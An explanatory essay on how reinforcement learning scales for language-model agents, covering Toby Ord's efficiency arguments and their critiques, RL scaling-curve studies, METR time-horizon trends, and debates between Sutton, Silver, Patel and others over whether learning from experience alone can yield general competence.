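Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a language model very little to learn from per unit of computation.

In pretraining, the model predicts a token and immediately sees the right one. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, so that is the most a model can learn from each token. Once it predicts text fairly well, Ord estimates, a new token tells it about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single bit:

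| Training | Tokens per piece of feedback | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 |
| RL on competition mathematics | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 |
| RL on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours | about 1 million | under 0.000001 |

The last row rests on Ord's guess at how many tokens OpenAI's o3 wrote on such tasks. Even one bit is a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

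H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1%, because the model nearly always fails and the result is no surprise.

Ord himself lists reasons to give the argument less weight. It limits how much a model could learn but doesn't show how much it does learn. Rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit. A bit about whether the agent completed its task is also worth more than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty online comment, which pretraining treats as equally important. Teacher models that score every token, as in the last stage of training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also get around the limit. The argument explains why RL needs so many rollouts, but it can't predict how much an agent gains from them.

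### Why 10,000 times more training might equal 100 times more thinking

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains as scaffolds, prompting and similar additions. Most of the additions they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Those figures are for models with little or no RL on long tasks.

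Ord compares RL compute with inference compute, using charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), starts from two panels that show o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One panel increases RL compute about 100 times and the other increases inference compute about 100 times. He reads them roughly as follows:

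| What grows 100 times | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | 20% → 80% | 30 points |
| RL compute | 33% → 66% | 16.5 points |

Ord treats the RL line as half as steep as the inference line. A gain of 60 points then takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) or four in RL compute (10,000 times as much). Multiplying RL compute by x gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by √x. The unrounded readings in the table give 3.6 tenfold increases in RL compute, or about 4,300 times as much, so 10,000 is only a rough figure.

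A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 is consistent with the rule. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, close to the 3.2-fold (√10) reduction that the rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but that figure is Ord's assumption.

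These increases in RL were cheap at first because RL used so little computation to begin with. If RL starts at 1% of the compute spent on pretraining, each tenfold increase changes the total as follows:

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

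By Ord's rule, each step helps as much as using about three times as many tokens on each task. The first step requires 9% more training compute, and the last requires more than nine times as much. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that xAI had already reached the row where RL and pretraining use equal compute.

Ord therefore predicted a slowdown. In his October 2025 blog post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected perhaps one more jump from a further tenfold increase, and in the paper version a few weeks later he allowed for one or two. He thought cheap gains from RL would end after that. He also believed that pretraining had stopped scaling, so most further progress would have to come from spending more on inference for every task.

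### Thin data and falling prices

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, and that RL helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs.

Its main objection is to the assumption that high costs per task will last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general decline at five- to tenfold a year. It warns that this may overstate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially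 well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

Falling inference prices also make the cost of the run harder to recover. If the $0.50 saved per task shrinks fivefold a year along with the price of inference, a company with 10,000 tasks a day recovers its $200,000 in 44 days instead of 40. A company with 1,000 tasks a day, which would need 400 days at constant prices, never recovers the money because its total savings level off at about $113,000. At that rate of decline, the run never pays off below about 1,760 tasks a day.

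Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000 figure. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose scales had no numbers, although his later paper uses a version of the o1 chart with numbers. The slope can also depend on the training method. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, a newer RL recipe improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. If the same were true for the largest models, the RL line would be as steep as the inference line, and the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 100. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only how much the ratio could change.

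Comparisons between released models are also hard to interpret because o1, o3 and GPT-5 may differ in their pretrained models, data and algorithms as well as in their amount of RL. If those other changes improved o3, Ord's method overestimates the returns to RL. It could also underestimate them. Epoch AI notes that much of the work since o1 has applied RL to new kinds of task, and a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure improvement on those. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger, so the ratio remains a rough estimate for one benchmark and one company.

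### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, avoided these problems by running the experiments themselves. Their study, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the results of each run to the curve

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) · 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL, in GPU-hours.
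- R_C is the share of new problems that the model solves after that much RL, and R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share it would reach with unlimited RL.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 and B = 1, the model solves 40% of problems after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the compute adds 10 points the first time and 6 points the second, and further RL can add at most 4 more. Ord's straight lines correspond to the steep middle part of such a curve.

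In the longest run, the team trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. A developer can therefore use a cheaper run to estimate whether a larger one is worth the money, but only for the same model and training problems.

The choice of method can change the ceiling itself. Using more precise numbers in one step of the calculation raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 for a basic recipe. Runs with larger batches and longer outputs improved more slowly at first but ended higher, so a short trial can favour the wrong method. A larger model also helped. Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its weights at a time, passed the 8B model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout took more compute to pretrain and uses more per token, so the total saving is smaller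 than the saving in RL compute.

All of this concerns mathematics and, in one test, short programming problems. Khatri and colleagues leave the study of RL for multi-turn agents to future work.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer who knows how much to spend still has to decide what to buy with it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed number of rollouts:

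C = B_p · n · M

Here C is the total number of rollouts, B_p the number of problems in each batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of weight updates. With 32 problems per batch, 1,638,400 rollouts are enough for 6,400 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 100 updates with 512.

In experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours on models with 4 to 8 billion weights, the best number of rollouts per problem (n) was small for small compute budgets. It grew with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems it levelled off at 512, and even 2,048 rollouts brought no further gain. On harder problems it levelled off earlier, because with a large n much of the compute goes to problems that the model never solves. Changing the number of problems per batch moved the score on the easier set by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing n.

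Verification also uses part of the compute budget when another model does it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, dividing a roughly constant amount of compute among generating rollouts, updating the weights and computing rewards. With simple rules as the verifier, training reward was highest when updates took about 72% of the compute. With a 7B model that scored each reasoning step, the best share was about 44%, partly because the scoring model used some of the compute.

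Using a model as the verifier took more compute but made little difference to the final answers. The best 3B model trained this way answered 71.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained with a pass-or-fail reward, a gap of three questions in 500. These results come from one model family, with only two rollouts per problem and few repeated runs. A model verifier could still be worth the extra compute for work that simple rules can't check.

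The best model size also depends on the compute budget. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch at Google DeepMind to play two video games. With ten times as much compute, the best plan was to use a network that needed about 2.7 times as much compute per step and train it for about 3.7 times as many steps. Their rules for batch size and learning rate came within about 2% of the best settings at ten times the compute. With 100 times the compute, the same approach set a new record in Craftax, the harder game.

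When Zheng and colleagues increased the network and the training together, performance rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. In Craftax, the larger agent would outscore the smaller one in roughly 78% of games. Khatri and colleagues' curve flattens because they kept the model and the problems the same and because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zheng and colleagues' agents had no pretraining, though. In Craftax, the best network also became smaller over part of the range as compute grew, so they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

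### What happened after Ord's forecast

The slowdown has not come. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord cited METR's earlier finding that this horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

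The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Progress on everyday work looks slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete reliably inside the company has grown much more slowly than METR's trend suggests. In October 2026, those agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the 23% in March, so this evidence does not show a slowdown either.

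Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled was reasonable when he wrote. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it then barely moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the training after pretraining and from longer reasoning.

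That period is useful evidence for RL because OpenAI's agents improved a great deal while its pretrained models, by this measure, hardly changed. The most likely explanations are RL and the extra inference compute it makes useful, though the loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each, or from better scaffolds.

Pretraining then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the research. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem,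 so two years of improvements arrived together. Mowshowitz reports that Ord himself suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

Because pretraining recovered, the progress of 2026 is weak evidence about the returns to RL. Nobody outside the companies knows how much RL compute went into the newest models, so the ratio of 10,000 to 100 remains untested. Ord was wrong, however, to conclude that inference would be the only compute left worth scaling.

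According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it gives most of the credit to AI assistance with research. In response, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, so Anthropic's change could be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later. OpenAI's faster pace lasted, which is hard to reconcile with RL gains that quickly run out.

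In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, but warned against relying on loss as a measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits to their models' loss. He objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, since it doesn't depend on RL at all, and that companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them to put more compute into RL. Because loss doesn't reflect RL, a company's loss curve can show when pretraining improved but not how good its agents are.

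### Who can afford which route

RL runs vary widely in size. Khatri and colleagues compared methods using single runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which was 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. A run of that size would take about 140 GPUs a month. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, which can supply 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

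Open models matter so much to smaller teams because they spare them the cost of pretraining, which took roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek. A team that wants a better repair agent can start from an open model and pay only for the RL, provided it has tasks to train on. Two or three thousand tasks were enough for Peng and colleagues and for Du and colleagues. For a company with a large, steady supply of similar tasks, this can be cheaper than paying for a heavy scaffold indefinitely.

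The largest companies can justify much bigger training runs because they have so many users. If a company handles a billion tasks a week and a run saves one cent on each, a run costing $100 million pays for itself in ten weeks. The company can also put the improvement into every product that uses the model.

Customers of closed models pay per task and can improve only the scaffold. Heavy use can be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Scaffolds with equal scores can differ several-fold in cost, so cutting wasted tokens may be the cheapest improvement for a heavy user. Someone with a few hundred tasks a month is unlikely to recoup the cost of an RL run, or of much work on the scaffold, before a better or cheaper model replaces the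 one it was built for.

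## Can learning alone produce general competence?

RL has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, and some researchers expect it to produce agents that can handle almost any task. Others think general agents will always need human knowledge or human-designed parts. In this dispute, "learning alone" can mean three different things:

- **No human data.** The agent learns only from its own attempts and never imitates people or their writing.
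- **No scaffold at run time.** The trained model works without software that engineers wrote to guide it.
- **No built-in structure.** The network starts with as few assumptions about its tasks as possible.

A system can meet one of these conditions and break the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of RL and a Turing Award winner, wrote the best-known argument for learning, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and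 the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps immediately, but the gains level off and the added complexity makes the system harder to scale.

"The Bitter Lesson" supports less than people sometimes claim. Sutton names two methods that scale, learning and search, and search is software that runs while the system is in use. The essay is therefore consistent with a scaffold that makes several attempts and picks the best one, but not with a scaffold full of instructions for fixing bugs. The speech and vision systems it cites also learned from huge collections of human-made examples, so they are evidence for building in less structure but not for doing without human data.

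The shrinking lead of large scaffolds on software repair fits Sutton's pattern. EngineAgent's index of one company's software is an exception, because it holds facts that a better model would still have to look up. Sutton's claim is also about the long run, so an engineer whose product has to work this year can gain from a scaffold that the next model makes useless. Sutton later called the lesson an observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

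### One reward in a rich world

Silver, Singh, Sutton and a colleague, all at DeepMind, made a stronger claim about RL itself in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can arise from maximising a single reward in a complex environment.

"Reward Is Enough" uses a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger as its main example. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody has to set perception, memory or social intelligence as separate goals, because the squirrel already needs them to get food. The paper argues that almost any reward would lead to such abilities. For example, an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects would eventually need to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

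The paper does not test this claim experimentally. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that the team mostly repeats it because it fits known solutions. The criticism of the evidence is fair. Silver and colleagues admit that some reward can be found for any behaviour, so describing a squirrel as a reward maximiser proves little. Their claim becomes testable only when it predicts that a simple reward will produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly.

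### Can one number express every goal?

A separate question is whether a reward can represent every goal. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have to balance several objectives, and that combining them into one number loses information.

Suppose an agent can work in three ways that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. A designer who wants a reasonable amount of both would choose (4, 4). If the reward is a weighted sum with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the three options earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so no weight makes the agent choose the balanced option.

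The designer could instead reward the smaller of the two totals. That works, but the reward depends on everything the agent has done, and standard RL theory assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks fit no Markov reward. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

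The same problem can come up in coding. Suppose an agent may indent two files with tabs or spaces, as long as both files match. If the reward scores each file separately, and all-tabs and all-spaces are both optimal, then either choice is optimal in each file, so using tabs in one and spaces in the other is optimal too. A reward that scores both files together avoids this.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them. The preferences must satisfy four classical conditions:

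- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into both sides does not change a preference.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already guarantee a reward, although it may depend on the whole history. It is the change in the value of the history after each step, the same subtraction as in the progress measure Φ. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The value u of a history then takes the form

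u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is a step, h is what follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts the future. A Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

Some ordinary goals break them. Consider the rule "never leak a password, whatever the benefit". Finishing the task safely is better than leaving it undone, which is better than a leak. But no gamble between finishing and leaking is exactly as good as leaving the task undone, because any chance of a leak makes the gamble worse. That breaks continuity. If the agent earns 1 for finishing, 0 for doing nothing and −L for a leak, it accepts any risk q of a leak for which

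(1 − q) − L · q > 0, or q < 1 / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 999, it accepts risks below 0.1%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward can encode only goals whose values can always be compared and traded off. For example, a reward can't express the view that justice and mercy have no common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies other problematic goals, including those that involve risk and those about what remains possible, such as always being able to undo a change.

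For language-model agents, the limits of Markov rewards matter less than they seem to, because the verifier usually scores a whole rollout and can inspect everything in it. Absolute rules are a more serious problem, and another reason to enforce permissions in the scaffold.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an agent trained on a single reward number has no basis for adapting when its goals change, while an agent that tracks each objective separately could adapt almost at once. This supports giving agents richer feedback, but it doesn't weaken the case for learning from experience.

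### How much experience would it take?

Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn, and they acknowledge that learning fails in some artificial environments. LeCun (2022), in slides for a physics colloquium, described the difficulty in terms of information. In pure RL, the machine gets a few bits for some of its samples, while in self-supervised learning, where it predicts hidden parts of its input, it gets millions of bits per sample. Toby Ord later made much the same point about language models.

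Silver and colleagues reply that, besides learning from the reward itself, an agent can learn to predict what it will observe and can learn a value function, which estimates future reward from the current situation. If capturing a piece raises a chess agent's estimated chance of winning, that rise can reinforce the capture long before the game ends.

Today's language-model agents use little of this. PPO trains a value function as a second network, but GRPO has none. Most agent training leaves tool output out of the update, so the model isn't trained to predict what its commands will return. Singhal and colleagues got worse results when they included tool output. The reply therefore describes what a better learning method might do, and nobody has yet shown that such a method works for language models at scale.

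### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and what made games special

Go offers the cleanest test of learning without human data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first imitated moves from expert human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, and in 2017 it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then extended the same approach to chess and shogi. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Silver and colleagues note that it discovered new opening sequences and unusual shapes on the board.

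AlphaZero met only one of the three conditions:

| System | Human examples | Software around the network | Structure in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | expert games | rules of Go, tree search | convolutional layers |
| AlphaZero | none | rules of the game, tree search | convolutional layers |
| Language-model agent | text, code, often example sessions | scaffold with tools | transformer or a hybrid |

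Its tree search simulated possible moves before each turn, using rules that people had programmed. Its convolutional layers look for the same pattern at every position, which suits a board.

Three features of games made learning from scratch practical. The rules are exact, simulation is cheap, and the result is clear. Other tasks share these features to different degrees:

| Task | Exact rules? | Cheap simulation? | Clear result? |
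|---|---|---|---|
| Go | yes | yes | win or loss |
| Formal proof | yes | yes | a checker accepts or rejects it |
| Software repair | mostly | copies take time and computing | tests, which may be wrong |
| Running a project for a client | no | no | late and open to dispute |

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, as a recent success. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then produced about 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by working with a system that checks each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

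Results are more modest in open-ended worlds. The agents that Zheng and colleagues trained from scratch set a record in Craftax, a survival game. Dreamer, which trains largely on futures simulated by a model it has learned, mined diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but people chose the series of milestones that earned it rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes rewarding Minecraft agents with scores from MineCLIP, a model trained on videos of people playing, so the human data is used in the reward rather than as examples.

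These are still simulated games. The agents that companies sell for software and office work start from pretraining on human text, and no agent trained without it has shown comparable breadth. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents never moved beyond simulation, with its precise rewards, to the open-ended real world, and that the field moved away from RL because of the breadth of language models.

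### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think that the two traditions can now combine, and that data from agents' own experience will eventually dwarf human data. They argue that imitation limits what agents can achieve. If experts judge an agent's suggestions in advance, the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, people would report whether a cake tasted good rather than judge its recipe, and a health assistant's reward could combine a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

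They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years, instead of in separate sessions. To keep such an agent under a user's control, a second network could choose which measurements to reward, and the user's feedback would adjust that network. This partly answers the objection about changing goals, though the agent still maximises one number at any moment.

Real-world results take time, and Silver and Sutton expect this to naturally slow AI's improvement of itself. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that can't finish overnight. The same delay limits learning from experience. An agent that receives one useful result a month can't learn from millions of attempts, as AlphaZero did from its games, so it will depend on knowledge it already has or on a simulator.

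The claim that imitation sets a ceiling applies only to models that learn by imitation alone. By 2025, language models pretrained on human text and then trained further with RL had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, and OpenAI's unreleased model has since made progress on hundreds of research problems. Starting from human data did not stop these systems from going beyond it, at least in mathematics, where proofs can be checked.

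### Are language models a dead end?

In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said he thinks language models are the wrong starting point. They learn what a person would say, but he thinks an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world. Without a goal, in his view, no output is right or wrong, so nothing can confirm or correct what the model has absorbed. The model's weights also stay the same when something unexpected happens in use.

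RL partly addresses this. A reward for passing tests gives the model a goal, and the tests show whether it has succeeded. Patel pointed to the models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because an agent can compute the consequences of its steps, whereas it has to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them. Software falls somewhere in between. An agent can run a command and see what happens, but its training mostly teaches it which command to choose.

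The objection about frozen weights is the hardest to dismiss. Models do adapt within a session, as Patel pointed out, and they can abandon an approach when it fails. But that adaptation is lost when the session ends unless a scaffold saves it.

In a written reply, Patel argues that Sutton wrongly treats imitation learning and RL as opposites, when they are continuous and complementary. Pretraining resembles RL with very short episodes, in which the model predicts one token, gets immediate feedback, and adjusts. Pretraining also makes later RL possible, since GRPO has nothing to learn from if the model never succeeds at a task.

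Experiments on agents mostly support Patel. Peng and colleagues' browser agent gained more from RL after a little imitation than from RL alone, and pretraining had a similar effect in the chess study. Sutton told Patel that researchers can always start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but that historically they have become attached to the knowledge and lost to people who didn't. The narrowing that Peng and colleagues saw after heavy imitation is a technical version of this problem, though a little imitation still helped.

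The two men also had different examples of intelligence in mind. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, while Patel wanted to explain how people build semiconductors. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor thought this was why the two talked past each other. RL on language models has helped most with the abilities Patel cares about and less with movement and perception, which animals learn without text.

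### How far trained abilities carry over

Sutton also told Patel that current methods generalise badly. In his view, gradient descent finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, and nothing in the algorithm favours solutions that work on other problems. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who tried different designs until they found one that did.

The evidence on RL-trained language models is mixed. OpenAI's health-only training improved results outside health, but the models that Kim and colleagues trained with low support did badly once their tools were merged. Bai and colleagues reduced the performance loss in unfamiliar scaffolds by training models in varied ones. But people chose those training scaffolds, which is consistent with Sutton's claim that researchers supply the generalisation.

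Nobody can settle the question with the largest models, because outsiders don't know what data those models were trained on, an objection Sutton himself makes. A correct answer to a new problem may come from general skill or from a similar problem in the training data. The chess study avoided this difficulty by controlling all the data, but its networks were small and chess has exact rules.

### The case for designed structure

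Critics of Sutton reply that successful learning systems contain more human design than their supporters admit. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) points out that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so the networks did not have to learn this. Sutton does mention convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as the built-in structure that vision systems still use.

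Built-in structure can substitute for data, so how much structure is useful depends on how much data there is. In 2020, Google researchers compared a vision transformer with convolutional networks, which assume more about images. The transformer did worse when trained on about a million images and better when trained on 300 million. This is the pattern Sutton describes, but it also means that structure remains valuable where data is scarce, as it is for many real-world tasks.

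Neurosymbolic AI goes further by combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic, databases or programs. Supporters argue that a program applies a rule every time and lets people inspect the reasoning, whereas a network only approximates the rule and may break it in an unfamiliar case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that AlphaZero was evidence for built-in machinery, since it relied on programmed rules and tree search. AlphaProof is also neurosymbolic because it uses a formal proof system, and so, in a looser sense, is a coding agent that runs a compiler.

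Sutton argues that the contents of minds are too complex to design, so people should build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity. A proof checker is consistent with this view because it supplies the rules of the environment and leaves the agent to learn how to find proofs, whereas hand-written strategies for proving theorems would conflict with it. Sutton still accepts some built-in structure. In the Patel interview, he described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a component that represents the current situation, and a model of what actions lead to. LeCun's slides also propose a modular architecture. Sutton and LeCun disagree with the neurosymbolic camp mainly about whether the contents of the modules should be learned or designed by people.

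Results on scaffolds suggest that designed structure works well when people can state the rules of a problem completely, and that learning matters more when they can't. Hand-written planning code did well in Battleship, where the rules are exact, but hand-written search rules brought no gain in machine-learning competitions, where nobody can calculate the value of the next idea. People can't completely state the rules for most of the work they want agents to do.

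Some program always has to carry out the model's requests, so a claim of "no scaffold" is defensible only if it means that no software tells the model how to do the task.

### Learning after deployment

The two positions differ most on learning during use. A new employee learns a company's clients, systems and unwritten habits, which no training set could have contained. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way. They base their case on the "big world hypothesis" in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

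For the same reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data a big mistake. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To generate data for it, experts would first have to work out how such a drone should fly, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to correct those simulators whenever they differ from real driving, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator.

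Oak Lab is less critical of human data than Sutton was in his remarks to Patel. Sutton now says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They scaled enormously with computation, but he expects the finite supply of human text to limit them. Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining and says the disagreement is about stopping there.

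Developers have three ways to let an agent learn during use:

| Method | What changes | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, skills and tools | the scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5 on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Updates from many users | the weights, in batches | Cursor has used it for two of its models |
| Updates from one stream of experience | the weights, continuously | tests on much smaller networks |

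The best evidence that agents can improve without changing their weights is the ARC-AGI-3 result from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, whose agents rewrote their own scaffolds. This would count as learning in Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper, since adaptation can happen through changes in weights or "in-context", according to a footnote. Sutton now emphasizes weights. A text record is limited because it has to fit in the context window or be retrieved at the right moment, and some skills are hard to put into words.

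According to Javed, Cursor updates the models behind its Tab and Composer features using data from many users. He considers this real continual learning but inefficient, because one user can't teach the model something specific without competing with everyone else. Updating on one person's data instead causes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning the new example damages what the network had already learned.

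Related damage also occurs in larger training runs. GLM-5, for example, lost skills over successive RL stages. Tiwari and colleagues found that alternating RL with prompt search left their model better able to learn a second task, which suggests that notes and weights may work better together than alone.

Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first is a separate step size for each weight:

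wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · gᵢ

Here wᵢ is a weight, gᵢ is the direction and strength of the correction from the new example, and ηᵢ is that weight's own step size. If two weights both receive a correction of 2, the one with step size 0.1 moves by 0.2 and the one with step size 0.0001 moves by 0.0002. The network would learn the step sizes too, so that most weights barely move and it keeps what it learned before.

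The second change addresses the network's ability to keep learning. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which become less varied as training continues. Sutton's group developed continual backprop, which works like ordinary training but also keeps introducing units with fresh random weights. The group reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained on one task after another eventually learned no better than shallow ones, while continual backprop kept them learning. The result doesn't show that the method stops networks from forgetting what they learned earlier.

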